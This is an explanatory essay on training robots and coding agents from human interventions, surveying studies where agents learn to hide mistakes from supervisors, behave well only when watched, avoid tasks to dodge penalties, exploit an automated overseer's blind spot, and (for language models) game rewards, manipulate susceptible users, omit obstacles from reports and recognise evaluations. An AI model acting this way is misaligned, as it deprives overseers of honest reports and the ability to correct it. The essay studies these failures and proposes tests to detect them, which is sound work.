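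A robot that takes the detour when supervised and the short route when unsupervised averages 44 points of reward, the most it can get, but its hidden score averages 29.

Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, one on-policy (A2C) and one off-policy (Rainbow), for a million steps each. Both learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent. In the same set of experiments, Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning, was indifferent to having its actions overridden, but that didn't help here because the supervisor's presence changes the reward.

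The totals also show what would happen if the robot could not tell whether the supervisor was there. It would have to choose one route for both cases. The short one would average (17 + 47)/2 = 32, so the detour would win with 41. If the supervisor is present with probability *p*, the detour wins whenever

$$47-30p<41$$

which means that an undetectable supervisor has to be present in only a little over 20% of episodes. This is the idea behind the randomised inspections that Leike and colleagues suggest. They also suggest a penalty that grows with how much the robot's actions depend on whether the supervisor is present. Neither idea was part of their experiments.

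The designers deliberately made concealment easy to learn in this grid. They gave the robot a direct signal of when it was safe to break the rule, and randomised whether the supervisor was present so that the robot would experience both cases. Leike and colleagues mention another version, by Stuart Armstrong, in which the supervisor sees only part of the grid and the robot can block the view. That version is closer to a robot arm in front of a glass, because the robot has to cause the lapse in supervision itself.

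A failure to explore can also look like concealment. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained language models on the same grid. The models settled on the short route almost immediately and never discovered the detour, which the paper attributes to a strong initial tendency to head straight for the goal. A model that never found the detour can't have learned to take the short route only when nobody is watching, so this result is better evidence of poor exploration than of sensitivity to the supervisor.

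### An automatic overseer with a blind spot

Software can replace the human supervisor once it has learned when they would step in. Saunders and colleagues tried this on three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game and blocked any action that would lead to a catastrophe, such as losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. Each blocked action was replaced with a safe one, and the learner received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the rest of training, which ran at full speed.

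The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, where the catastrophes were simple. In *Pong*, it did so even with a player that the researchers had previously trained to seek out the catastrophe.

*Road Runner* was harder because the player can score more by dying at the right moment. The death sends it back to part of level 1, where points are easier to get than on level 2. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare for most of training. After 16 million frames, the player found another way. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues think the Blocker did not detect the danger because the top of the screen looks different from the rest.

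| Overseer in *Road Runner* | Deaths per 10,000 frames |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Early Blocker | 20 |
| Blocker retrained on corrected labels | 1 |

The researchers looked through the 20,000 frames of training data, spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels, and retrained the Blocker. Some of the blind spot may therefore have come from errors by the people who labelled the data.

This meets all four conditions, and the agent had an extra incentive because an unblocked death earned points. It also shows how long a gap in oversight can go unused. Saunders and colleagues measured a pace of 0.8 seconds per observation for a person in *Pong*. At that pace, watching 16 million frames would take about five months, so a trial of a few days could end well before the agent finds the gap.

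The Blocker stopped learning when the person left, but the player kept changing. Christiano and colleagues saw a related problem when they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. The reward model captured only part of what the evaluators wanted, and maximising it led to strange behaviour. In *Pong*, some players avoided losing points but did not try to score, so rallies became extremely long. The researchers concluded that people should keep giving feedback as the policy learns.

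### Judging what nobody saw

How a person interprets a gap in what they see can decide whether hiding pays. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this for training on comparisons. They assume that the person sees only a sequence of observations $\vec o$, forms a belief *B* about what really happened, and compares runs by their expected return under that belief. If *G* is the true return of a run, the return it appears to have is

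$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=\sum_{\vec s'}B(\vec s'\mid\vec o)\,G(\vec s')$$

where $\vec s$ is the actual run, $\vec o$ is what the person sees of it, and the sum covers everything that could have happened. With enough comparisons, training favours the policy with the highest apparent return.

Suppose a good placement is worth 1 and a bad one −1, and the person sees every careful placement and no hasty one. Careful placing is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, and hasty placing is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the person assumes that 95% of the placements they can't see went well, hasty placing appears to be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the robot learns to block the view. If they assume that only half went well, hasty placing appears to be worth 0, and the robot stays in view.

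RLIF in effect makes the most optimistic assumption possible about steps without an intervention. Each one gets a reward of 0, whether the person watched the robot do it well or saw nothing.

Lang and colleagues split the gap between the apparent and the true return into two errors. The overestimation error $E^+$ is the amount by which the person overrates a run, and the underestimation error $E^-$ is the amount by which they underrate it. Averaged over a policy's runs, these satisfy

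$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)$$

where *J* is the policy's true average return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is its apparent one. Now compare a policy that looks best with the one that really is best. If the first is truly worse but looks at least as good, the difference $\bar E^+-\bar E^-$ must be larger for it. Either the person overrates it more, or they underrate it less.

Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation. Their example is a software assistant that hides the error messages from a failed installation, so that the user can't tell failure from success. In the second case, overjustification, the policy sacrifices some performance to make a good impression. A kitchen robot might stop to turn each glass towards a suspicious supervisor, which would prevent unnecessary doubts but slow down the work. A designer who reacts to concealment by telling supervisors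 to distrust everything they can't see may cause overjustification instead.

If the designer knows how the person forms beliefs and includes this in the model, the comparisons sometimes contain enough information to recover the true return. In other cases several returns remain possible, and choosing the wrong one can lead to very bad results. In practice, it is hard to know what the person believes. A supervisor may not be able to say how often they assume that an unseen placement went well.

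The theory covers comparisons between whole runs and assumes unlimited data and a person whose choices follow a simple rule. An intervention, by contrast, happens while the robot is still moving and can prevent the mistake. The argument about overrating still applies to RLIF, because RLIF also trains the policy on what the supervisor saw rather than on what happened.

### How well people can watch

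Reaction time also makes a supervisor more likely to miss some mistakes than others. Saunders and colleagues' figure of 0.8 seconds per observation comes from people watching a simple game that the researchers had slowed down. An arm that chooses ten actions per second performs eight in that time, so the penalty for a quick mistake is likely to fall on a later action, and quick mistakes can be penalized less than slow ones of the same severity. Slowing the robot down helps with some tasks, but it doesn't slow other motion, such as a glass falling.

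As a policy improves, the supervisor also has less to react to. Early in training on *Pong*, about one observation in 166 involved an attempted catastrophe. Once the player had learned to avoid catastrophes, this fell to about one in 100,000. At 0.8 seconds per observation, the average time between attempts grew from about two minutes to 22 hours. A supervisor probably couldn't watch closely for that long to catch one mistake.

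The person could not safely have left either. The player still attempted a catastrophe about once every hundred episodes, because it kept forgetting how bad catastrophes were. Long after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped completely only when Saunders and colleagues switched off both learning and randomness.

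Fatigue probably makes a supervisor miss some kinds of mistakes more than others, so it does more than scale the penalty for all mistakes equally. A tired person will still notice a glass shattering, but may miss one that the robot has left too close to the edge of the shelf. If the robot's inputs include a clock, or just the evening light through the window, its policy can come to depend on the supervisor's tiredness even though nothing in the data records it.

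Over-trust distorts the intervention count even when the robot hides nothing. Suppose the robot makes 10 mistakes per 100 glasses in its first week, and an alert supervisor notices 9. Later it makes 8, but the supervisor has come to trust it and notices only 60% of them, or about 5. Interventions have nearly halved, although mistakes have fallen by only a fifth.

This can also affect training, because RLIF reuses old recordings whose penalties date from when the supervisor was more alert. A way of placing glasses that failed 10% of the time in the first week has an average penalty of 0.09. A new way that fails just as often has an average penalty of 0.06 because the supervisor is now more trusting, so training prefers it even though it is no better. Giving old recordings less weight would reduce this bias, but it would also waste some of the supervisor's earlier effort.

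Most of the experiments with human supervisors were too short to show much about supervisors missing mistakes. Training with RLIF, HACO or PVP4Real took less than an hour per task, so the results don't show how the same people would perform in the sixth hour of a shift.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) points out that existing systems generally rely on the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. It gives the last two tasks to a second learned agent and keeps the person only as a safety backstop. Such an agent doesn't get tired, but it can have blind spots like the Blocker's. Because it keeps learning alongside the robot's policy, it may be able to eliminate some of them if something else reveals the mistakes it missed.

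### Physical robots

None of the studies described so far reports that a physical robot trained on interventions learned concealment. The fake grasp was learned in simulation, from comparisons rather than interventions, and the other demonstrations used grids and video games. Langlois and Everitt's evolution strategies, which behaved well only in the simulation where the supervisor tested them, were also solving a toy problem.

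The physical experiments gave the robots little opportunity to hide mistakes. RLIF's operator sat in front of the arm, and the lane-following car's safety driver sat inside it, so their chance of noticing a mistake can't have depended much on how the robot made it. That is different in warehouses and homes, where a robot works behind shelves and around corners, often with its back to the only person in the room.

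## Measuring success separately from interventions

Under RLIF, a robot can get a higher reward by staying away from the task or hiding its mistakes, because the reward depends only on whether the supervisor reacted. The main safeguard is to measure the outcome independently of the supervisor's reactions. In the kitchen, someone could count the glasses safely on the shelf at the end of the day.

Take the robot that could place glasses carefully in view, with 10 mistakes and 9 interventions per 100 glasses, or hastily behind its arm, with 30 mistakes and 6 interventions. Suppose it can also wait, and that it earns a reward of *w* for each glass it places correctly by itself. With a penalty of 1 per intervention, the average reward per glass is

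$$\text{careful: }0.9w-0.09\qquad \text{hasty: }0.7w-0.06\qquad \text{waiting: }0$$

Careful placing beats waiting once *w* exceeds 0.1, and beats hasty placing once *w* exceeds 0.15, so a success reward worth a fifth of the penalty would be enough here. But the count has to include the glasses behind the robot's arm, and a camera next to the supervisor would miss many of the mistakes the supervisor misses.

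Pronovost and colleagues rely on a prior policy to keep the robot on task, but they note that a designer who knows more about the task can add that knowledge to the method's objective as an extra reward. Several recent systems use a success reward and drop the intervention penalty.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, which trains robot arms on precise tasks such as assembling a computer motherboard. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, which the company Physical Intelligence uses to improve a general-purpose robot model. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes an older system, Sirius, which lets a robot keep learning while it works under supervision but trains without a success reward.

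| | Source of the reward | Corrections | The robot's steps just before a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | A classifier that recognises the finished task | Enter training more often than the robot's own steps | Ordinary experience |
| RECAP | A person's verdict on each attempt, and the time taken | Always count as good | Good or bad, depending on estimated progress |
| Sirius | None, because it copies weighted data | High weight | Low weight |

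### HIL-SERL: rewarding the finished task

HIL-SERL uses the same learning algorithm as RLIF but a different reward. Before training, an operator steers the robot through the task and collects about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A neural network learns from camera images to distinguish success from failure. The robot then gets a positive reward when the network classifies the task as complete, and 0 otherwise.

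A robot that hovers earns nothing, and because of discounting, a quick success is worth more than a slow one.

The system keeps two stores of data, one that starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and one that collects the robot's experience. Corrections go into both, while the robot's own steps go only into the second. Each round of training draws equally from the two, so corrections get extra weight. The system doesn't label the steps before a takeover as bad, but their estimated value still falls if they rarely lead to success.

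This works somewhat less well when the person finishes the task during the takeover, because the classifier rewards that too. A bad grasp followed by a 20-step rescue could get a value of up to 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, as if it had been a good start. Later training can correct the error, since the value targets depend on what the current policy would do next, but those estimates are poor early on. Luo and colleagues advise operators against repeatedly making long takeovers that end in success, because these cause the value function to overestimate and make training unstable. The simulated cars that learned to force takeovers had a stronger version of this problem, because the person's driving counted in the car's favour.

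HIL-SERL succeeded in every test trial on every task, with 100 trials for nearly all of them. Policies trained by imitation had an average success rate of 49.7%, and only 29% on inserting a memory card. For most tasks, the imitation method was HG-DAgger with the same number of episodes and a similar number of interventions. HIL-SERL's policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for most tasks.

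The success reward was not enough on its own. Trained without corrections but with about ten times as many demonstrations, the robot inserted the memory card in 48% of trials and never assembled a car dashboard. A robot that never completes the task never receives the reward, and corrections get it close enough to succeed and start learning from the reward.

Even 100 successes in 100 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. Luo and colleagues also say that they did not vary the conditions extensively or test in unstructured environments.

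The intervention rate fell to zero during training, but this is weaker evidence of improvement than the success rate. Operators intervened often at first and deliberately cut back as the policy improved, so the procedure caused some of the fall. Success during training can also mislead. The researchers warn that HG-DAgger's training curve probably overstates what its policy could do alone, because frequent takeovers led to successes.

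### RECAP: rewarding success and speed

RECAP trains a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. It then practises a particular task, such as making espresso, sometimes with an expert who can take over.

People judge each attempt on several measures of quality, which the researchers combine into a verdict of success or failure. The reward at step *t* of an attempt that ends at step *T* is

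$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } t=T \text{ and the attempt succeeded}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t=T \text{ and the attempt failed}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A successful attempt therefore scores minus the number of steps it took. The large constant $C_{\text{fail}}$ keeps a quick failure from scoring better than a slow success. Standing still also scores badly, because the robot loses a point per step and then fails when time runs out.

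A value function *V* learns to predict this score from the camera images. RECAP uses it to judge each action by its advantage, which measures whether the next 50 steps went better than expected:

$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+49}r_k+V(o_{t+50})-V(o_t)$$

Suppose the value function estimates that 400 steps remain, and 50 steps later it estimates 330. The advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, so the robot has saved 20 steps. If the robot had fumbled a cup and the second estimate were 390, the advantage would be −40.

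While the robot practices a task, the researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from its own attempts counts as good. The policy trains on all the data, with a text label marking each action as good or bad. When the robot runs, its input always includes the "good" label. This lets the policy learn from poor attempts without reproducing them.

Every correction gets the "good" label, which is reasonable only if the expert always corrects well. The label for steps before a takeover depends on their advantage, so those steps can still count as good if a person interrupts a robot that was doing fine.

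However, the person's help may distort the value function. It is trained on whole attempts, including those a person rescued, so a state from which the robot would have failed alone can look safer than it is. Attempts without interventions help to correct this. For assembling cardboard boxes, each round of practice included 600 attempts without interventions and 360 with them.

Amin and colleagues measure both the success rate and throughput, the number of successful attempts per hour. Practice more than doubled throughput on making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. Throughput is a good check on task avoidance because a robot cannot raise it by waiting.

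The results for T-shirts and shorts show why interventions alone would not have been enough. The robot became almost as fast as the people who collected the data, so they had trouble correcting it. Practice on this task used no corrections, yet throughput rose by 50% over two rounds.

In another experiment, an attempt counted as a success only if the folded shirt's collar was centred and facing up. The robot had often got this wrong, but after two rounds of practice it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this training used no intervention data, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for what appears to be the same experiment, so it is unclear how much the corrections contributed.

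### Sirius: when every recorded run succeeds

In Sirius, a person makes sure that every task gets done, so that the robot can do useful work from the start. All the recorded runs therefore end in success, and the outcome can't show which of the robot's actions were good. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning methods struggled to learn values from such data.

They use the interventions to weight the data instead. The policy maximises

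$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[w(s,a)\log\pi(a\mid s)\bigr]$$

where *w* is high for corrections and low for the robot's steps just before them. Intervention-weighted regression also favours corrections, but copies those earlier steps like any others. On two simulated and two real tasks, Liu and colleagues report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than the best earlier methods.

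Sirius doesn't penalize interventions, so it gives the robot no direct reason to avoid the supervisor. But the robot will copy mistakes that nobody notices. Recording whether the team finished the task won't help if the supervisor repairs every visible failure.

Comparing how far intervention rates fall in different systems can also mislead. *ARMADA* (2025) reports that its system's intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of fine-tuning, while Sirius's fell by 8.8. But ARMADA needed more interventions than Sirius in the first round, because of a feature called adaptive rewinding, so its rate had more room to fall. The final rates would better indicate how much help each robot needs.

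### Rewarding progress on long tasks

A reward that comes only at the end gives little guidance during a long task. Bıyık criticises methods that penalise every intervention equally, and describes a separate source of reward called ReWiND, a model that uses a video of the robot and the instruction to estimate how much of the task is complete.

Demonstrations rarely include failures, so ReWiND creates some by playing part of a video backwards. If a six-frame video shows a robot approaching a cup, the training example might run forward to the fourth frame and then back to the second, so that the end looks like the robot dropping the cup. The progress target rises from 1/6 to 4/6, then falls to 2/6. Videos paired with the wrong instruction get a target of zero.

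The designers also limit the model's information about each frame's position in the video. Otherwise it could estimate progress from elapsed time and reward a robot for hovering long enough.

Work on vision-language-action models continues to combine these techniques. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) reviews ConRFT, which combines cloning with Q-learning, and HAPO, which uses interventions to steer a model away from unsatisfactory movements. It criticizes such methods for making the robot learn a whole task by reinforcement learning instead of treating the task's stages separately.

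*ReF-HIL* (2026) trains a robot arm with human corrections on five real tasks. It reports autonomous success, human intervention and speed, and tests the final policies in separate runs without human intervention. Separate testing matters even when training used a good success reward, because a classifier or progress model can also misjudge some cases.

### Testing the finished policy

A designer who wants to know why interventions fell can test the policy in five steps. The designer should keep the policy fixed throughout and run the same tests on a copy saved before the training on interventions.

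The first step is to run the policy without the supervisor. If a policy succeeds alone 60% of the time and a person rescues 80% of its failures, the two together succeed 92% of the time, which makes the robot look much better than it is. Where running it alone is too dangerous, a person can stop the robot to prevent damage, as long as each stop counts as a failure. The designer should fix the number of tasks and the time limit in advance, and count tasks that the robot never starts. An increase in correct results suggests that the robot is making fewer mistakes, while more unfinished tasks suggest that it is avoiding correction. If the robot finishes as many tasks as before but gets more of them wrong than the supervised runs suggested, it may be concealing mistakes.

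Next, the designer should report the success rate alongside the intervention rate, and calculate both per task offered, because a robot could halve its interventions per hour by waiting half the time. If interventions and mistakes both fall while the robot attempts as many tasks as before, it has improved. If only interventions fall, the robot may be hiding mistakes or the supervisor may be paying less attention. If mistakes fall only because the robot attempts fewer tasks, it is avoiding tasks.

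The third step is to change the supervisor, the viewpoint and the intervention rule, one at a time. A new policy that makes fewer mistakes should keep most of its advantage over the old one under each change. If interventions on the new policy jump when someone watches from the other side, the robot was making mistakes out of view. If they jump when the supervisor also has to step in for stalling, the robot was avoiding the task. The old policy is a useful control because a stricter supervisor will interrupt both policies more often. Alternating between the policies at random, without telling the supervisor which is running, also shows whether the usual supervisor has become less attentive.

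Then someone should review a random sample of tasks that caused no intervention, either by inspecting the result, such as the glass on the shelf, or by using a camera with a different view from the supervisor's. Finding few faults among completed tasks suggests the robot is making fewer mistakes, while finding many suggests concealment. Many tasks with nothing to inspect suggest avoidance. The sample only has to be large enough to estimate how many mistakes there are, whereas the audit used in training has to catch enough of them to remove the incentive to hide them.

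Finally, the designer should compare watched and unwatched runs, choosing at random which runs a person watches. The person should not intervene, since that would change the result. Low mistake rates in both kinds of run suggest that the robot has really improved. If it makes more mistakes when nobody is there, that suggests it hides the problem when it detects a person. A robot that does little in both kinds of run is avoiding the task. This comparison can miss a robot that always works with its arm blocking the view, because it behaves the same way with or without a person there.

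### An invented set of results

The numbers below are invented. A kitchen robot receives 100 glasses in each test, and each of four differently trained policies has reduced interventions from 18 to 5.

| Result per 100 glasses, unless stated | Before | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions, usual supervisor | 18 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Correct without a supervisor | 78 | 93 | 24 | 74 | 74 |
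| Never picked up | 2 | 1 | 70 | 1 | 1 |
| Interventions, seen from the other side | 18 | 5 | 5 | 23 | 5 |
| Interventions, if stalling counts | 20 | 6 | 75 | 6 | 6 |
| Faulty among placements without an intervention | 3% | 1% | 4% | 21% | 1% |
| Mistakes with a person present / absent | 20 / 20 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 | 25 / 25 | 6 / 25 |

Policy A has improved, but Policy B makes fewer mistakes only because it leaves 70 glasses untouched. Among the 30 it picks up, it gets one in five wrong, about the same rate as before.

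Policies C and D both place 74 glasses correctly when running alone, slightly fewer than before training. C blocks the supervisor's view, but the second viewpoint and the random review reveal its mistakes. D is careful whenever a person is present, so those two tests show nothing unusual, but comparing watched and unwatched runs reveals the difference.

Real results would be harder to interpret, because a policy can improve and avoid the task at the same time. With only 100 glasses, a difference between 5 and 9 interventions could easily be due to chance.

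### California's disengagement reports

California turned an intervention count for self-driving cars into a public measure. Companies that tested cars on its roads had to report each year how far the cars drove and how often the safety driver took over or the system gave up control. Journalists and others divided the miles by the number of these disengagements and ranked the companies by the result.

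Critics objected that the result depended on where a company drove and what it told its safety drivers. Companies also had some discretion over which takeovers to report, because the rule covered only technology failures and takeovers needed for safety. Waymo and Cruise, two of the largest testers, argued publicly in 2020 that the figure was a poor way to judge or compare their cars.

The choice of roads can greatly change a car's average number of miles per takeover. Suppose a car needs one takeover per 1,000 miles in the city and one per 20,000 miles on the freeway. If it splits its miles evenly between the two, it averages about 1,900 miles per takeover. If it drives 90% of them on the freeway, it averages about 6,900. The average more than triples because the car drives less in the city, even though the car itself hasn't improved.

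The rules California adopted in 2026 use other measures. According to Truck News' *California sets rules for testing, deployment of autonomous trucks*, reporting will focus on events such as system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* adds that companies must report more about collisions and miles driven, and that some rules took effect immediately while others will be phased in. Neither summary mentions disengagements, but the state may still require the old reports on them.

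Counting immobilised vehicles helps catch failures that a takeover count can miss. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports that driverless Waymo cars stalled and blocked intersections during a blackout in San Francisco. A stalled car with no safety driver is failing at its task, but it causes no disengagement of the older kind, in which a safety driver takes over.

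The rules also give people outside the companies a larger part in judging the cars. Land Line reports that police in San Bruno stopped a driverless car after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but could not issue a citation because it had no driver. Police can now send the company a notice when its car commits a moving violation. CBS News reports that the industry's trade association did not specifically address these notices but praised the rules for giving companies a clear path to testing and deployment.

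Companies could still meet some of the new requirements with easy driving. Truck News reports that they must complete 50,000 test miles with light vehicles, or 500,000 with heavy ones, first with a safety driver and then without one. If companies can choose where to drive, mileage alone will show little about how their vehicles handle difficult roads.

In November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's vehicles from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo's robotaxis normally carry no safety driver, so a count of safety-driver takeovers would have given little warning.

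## What this suggests for language-model agents

A language-model agent also works in a loop. The model reads the session so far, requests a tool call, such as running a command or editing a file, and reads the result. The model is the policy, and a user can stop it, refuse a request or take over the work, much as a safety driver can with a car. Coding agents are the best comparison with robots because there are published figures on how often people interrupt them, and one company has described what its model learned from users' reactions.

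### What each intervention leaves in the record

| Intervention on an agent | Nearest equivalent on a robot | What the record contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user stops the run | Emergency stop | The moment, and everything the agent did before it | A reason and a better action |
| The user refuses a permission | Override that leaves the run going | The exact action the agent proposed | What the user would have allowed |
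| The user edits the agent's work, then lets it continue | Takeover | The work before and after | The steps between |
| A monitor blocks an action and explains why | Override with a reason | The proposed action and the explanation | Whether the user would have objected |
| A monitor pauses the session so that the user can check it | Emergency stop | The session, the alert and the user's decision | A better action |

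A robot's supervisor usually corrects it through controls that match the policy's own actions, so the correction is an example the robot can copy. When a user edits a language-model agent's work, the result is a changed file. To learn from it as HG-DAgger does, the developer has to turn the edit into something the agent could have written. The developer also has to decide whether the edit was a correction, since people also change code when they have a new idea. Many corrections come in words, such as "Use the existing function", which describes a better action but leaves the agent to carry it out.

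When a user refuses a permission request, the transcript normally keeps the command the model wrote, followed by a message that the user refused it. This is a problem because the transcript then logs proposed actions, so the refusal looks like something the environment did in response. Langlois and Everitt showed that even Q-learning takes overrides into account when the log has that form.

Automated monitors can leave fuller records. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes one at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents. Before an action runs, a small model inspects it if the usual rules don't cover it. The model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and sends the agent an explanation, which often lets the agent find a safer way without involving the user. About 7% of chats lead to at least one interruption.

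A developer can also measure this monitor's intervention rule by running the monitor repeatedly on the same case. If it allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, Gomes and McPeak usually concluded that the instructions were too vague and tightened them. To learn something similar about human operators, Zhang and colleagues had to show people the same videos five times.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a whole session instead of single actions. OpenAI built it after pausing internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. The record then includes the user's judgment of whether the stop was right, as Kendall and colleagues' undo command also allowed for their car.

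Other stops are harder to interpret. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a flagged process unless its staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A halt may therefore mean that the model did something wrong, or only that nobody finished checking in time.

### How often people interrupt Claude Code

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people supervise agents. It examined millions of interactions through the company's public API and its coding agent, Claude Code, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*.

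The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. jc-aiwiki's notes on the study put the share above 40% for people who had used it at least 750 times. But according to the notes, experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work that follows a message from the user.

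The people who knew Claude Code best probably interrupted it nearly twice as often because their rule for intervening had changed, rather than because it made more mistakes for them. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens and rarely needs to press stop, whereas someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt. The Greek Courier's reprint of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that manual approval is the default setting, so some users may have switched it off because they already preferred more independence.

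If each interrupted turn carried a penalty of 1, the same behaviour would earn an average of −0.05 per turn with new users and −0.09 with experienced ones, entirely because the users differ. Other users may interrupt over style, or because they have changed their minds about the task.

gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that between August and December, Anthropic staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes the drop in interventions much easier to believe, but the two figures don't show how much of the drop came from better work, from more trust in the agent, or from giving it different tasks.

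The study also found that on complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. It may be asking when users want it to, like a robot that calls for help before a difficult grasp, but it may also be avoiding work, as a model did when Cursor trained it on users' reactions.

### Training on approval and on users' reactions

Training on human approval can make a language model more convincing without making it more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a model's answers. After training, the model was no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and 18.3% on programming problems.

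*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A model trained on many people's reactions can therefore learn a different policy for each kind of supervisor.

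A milder version of the problem reached users in April 2025, when OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

Composer, Cursor's coding model, is the case closest to the robots. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle in which Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and releases it again, as often as every five hours. When Cursor compared versions on live users, the updated model's edits stayed in the code more often (+2.28%), users sent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups (−3.13%), and responses came faster (−10.3%).

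Training also taught Composer two ways to avoid a bad reward without doing better work. One was to make invalid requests to use a tool on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding any example that contained an invalid request, so these failures never counted. Since a discarded example produces no update, nothing directly rewarded the invalid requests. Presumably training kept lowering the probability of valid requests that led to failure, and the invalid ones gained some of that probability. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as bad examples.

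The other escape was to ask questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits that the model made, and code that it did not write could not count against it. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if they reject it, while a question earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the user keeps the edit, editing is worth

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

so asking pays whenever *p* is below a half. Some of that is desirable, since an agent should ask when a request is unclear. Because of a quirk in Composer's actual reward, however, the incentive never reversed, and the rate of edits would have collapsed if Jackson and colleagues had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

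This is task avoidance in a language model that people were using for real work. It resembles the behavior of the lander that stayed away from the ground, except that the lander's supervisor was a program. The evidence is a short company post rather than a controlled experiment, but the company had little reason to invent an embarrassing fault in its own product.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed with live users than on a benchmark, because people trying to get work done will object, and each attempt then serves as a bug report. This applies only to faults that users notice, since a fault that misleads them earns a good reward and goes unreported. Both of the faults that Cursor caught were visible in its own statistics.

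Systems also differ in how they score a user's silence. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using data on which suggestions people accept and reject. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* presents an open-source system of this kind. It records a suggestion as rejected if the user does not accept it within ten seconds, even if the user is still reading it or has stepped away. RLIF would treat the same silence as harmless and give it a reward of 0.

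### The four conditions for concealment

Robots were likely to learn concealment when four conditions held: interventions lowered their return, their chance of being noticed depended on how they acted, their inputs revealed that dependence, and they discovered concealment through exploration. Developers partly determine how far coding agents meet these conditions.

Cursor's training lowered the reward when users reacted badly. In describing its session monitor, OpenAI says it turned the failures it had observed into new evaluations and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It does not mention subtracting reward when the monitor or a user stops a run. Anthropic's study uses interruptions to measure autonomy. But training can also penalize interventions unintentionally. If tests at the end of a run determine the reward, a run that the user stops halfway will usually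 fail them.

How a coding agent acts affects the chance that people notice its mistakes. Few people read every line it changes, and many rely on its summary. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, two models released in November 2026 were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. The cause may have nothing to do with interventions, but a user who relies on such reports will catch fewer mistakes.

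Frequent requests for permission can have the same effect, because people who see too many of them stop reading carefully, as Gomes and McPeak point out. Suppose one agent makes 5 requests in a session, 2 of them bad, and the user refuses 90% of the bad ones. Another makes 50 requests, 4 of them bad, and the tired user refuses only 30% of the bad ones. The second agent makes twice as many bad requests but gets 1.2 refusals per session instead of 1.8, so a penalty for each refusal would favour it.

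A coding agent's inputs contain far more information than a robot's about who is watching. They often describe its supervisor in plain language, including which commands need approval. Federico Cassano, a researcher at Cursor, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes recognise a simulated training environment and then behaves differently there. The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did.

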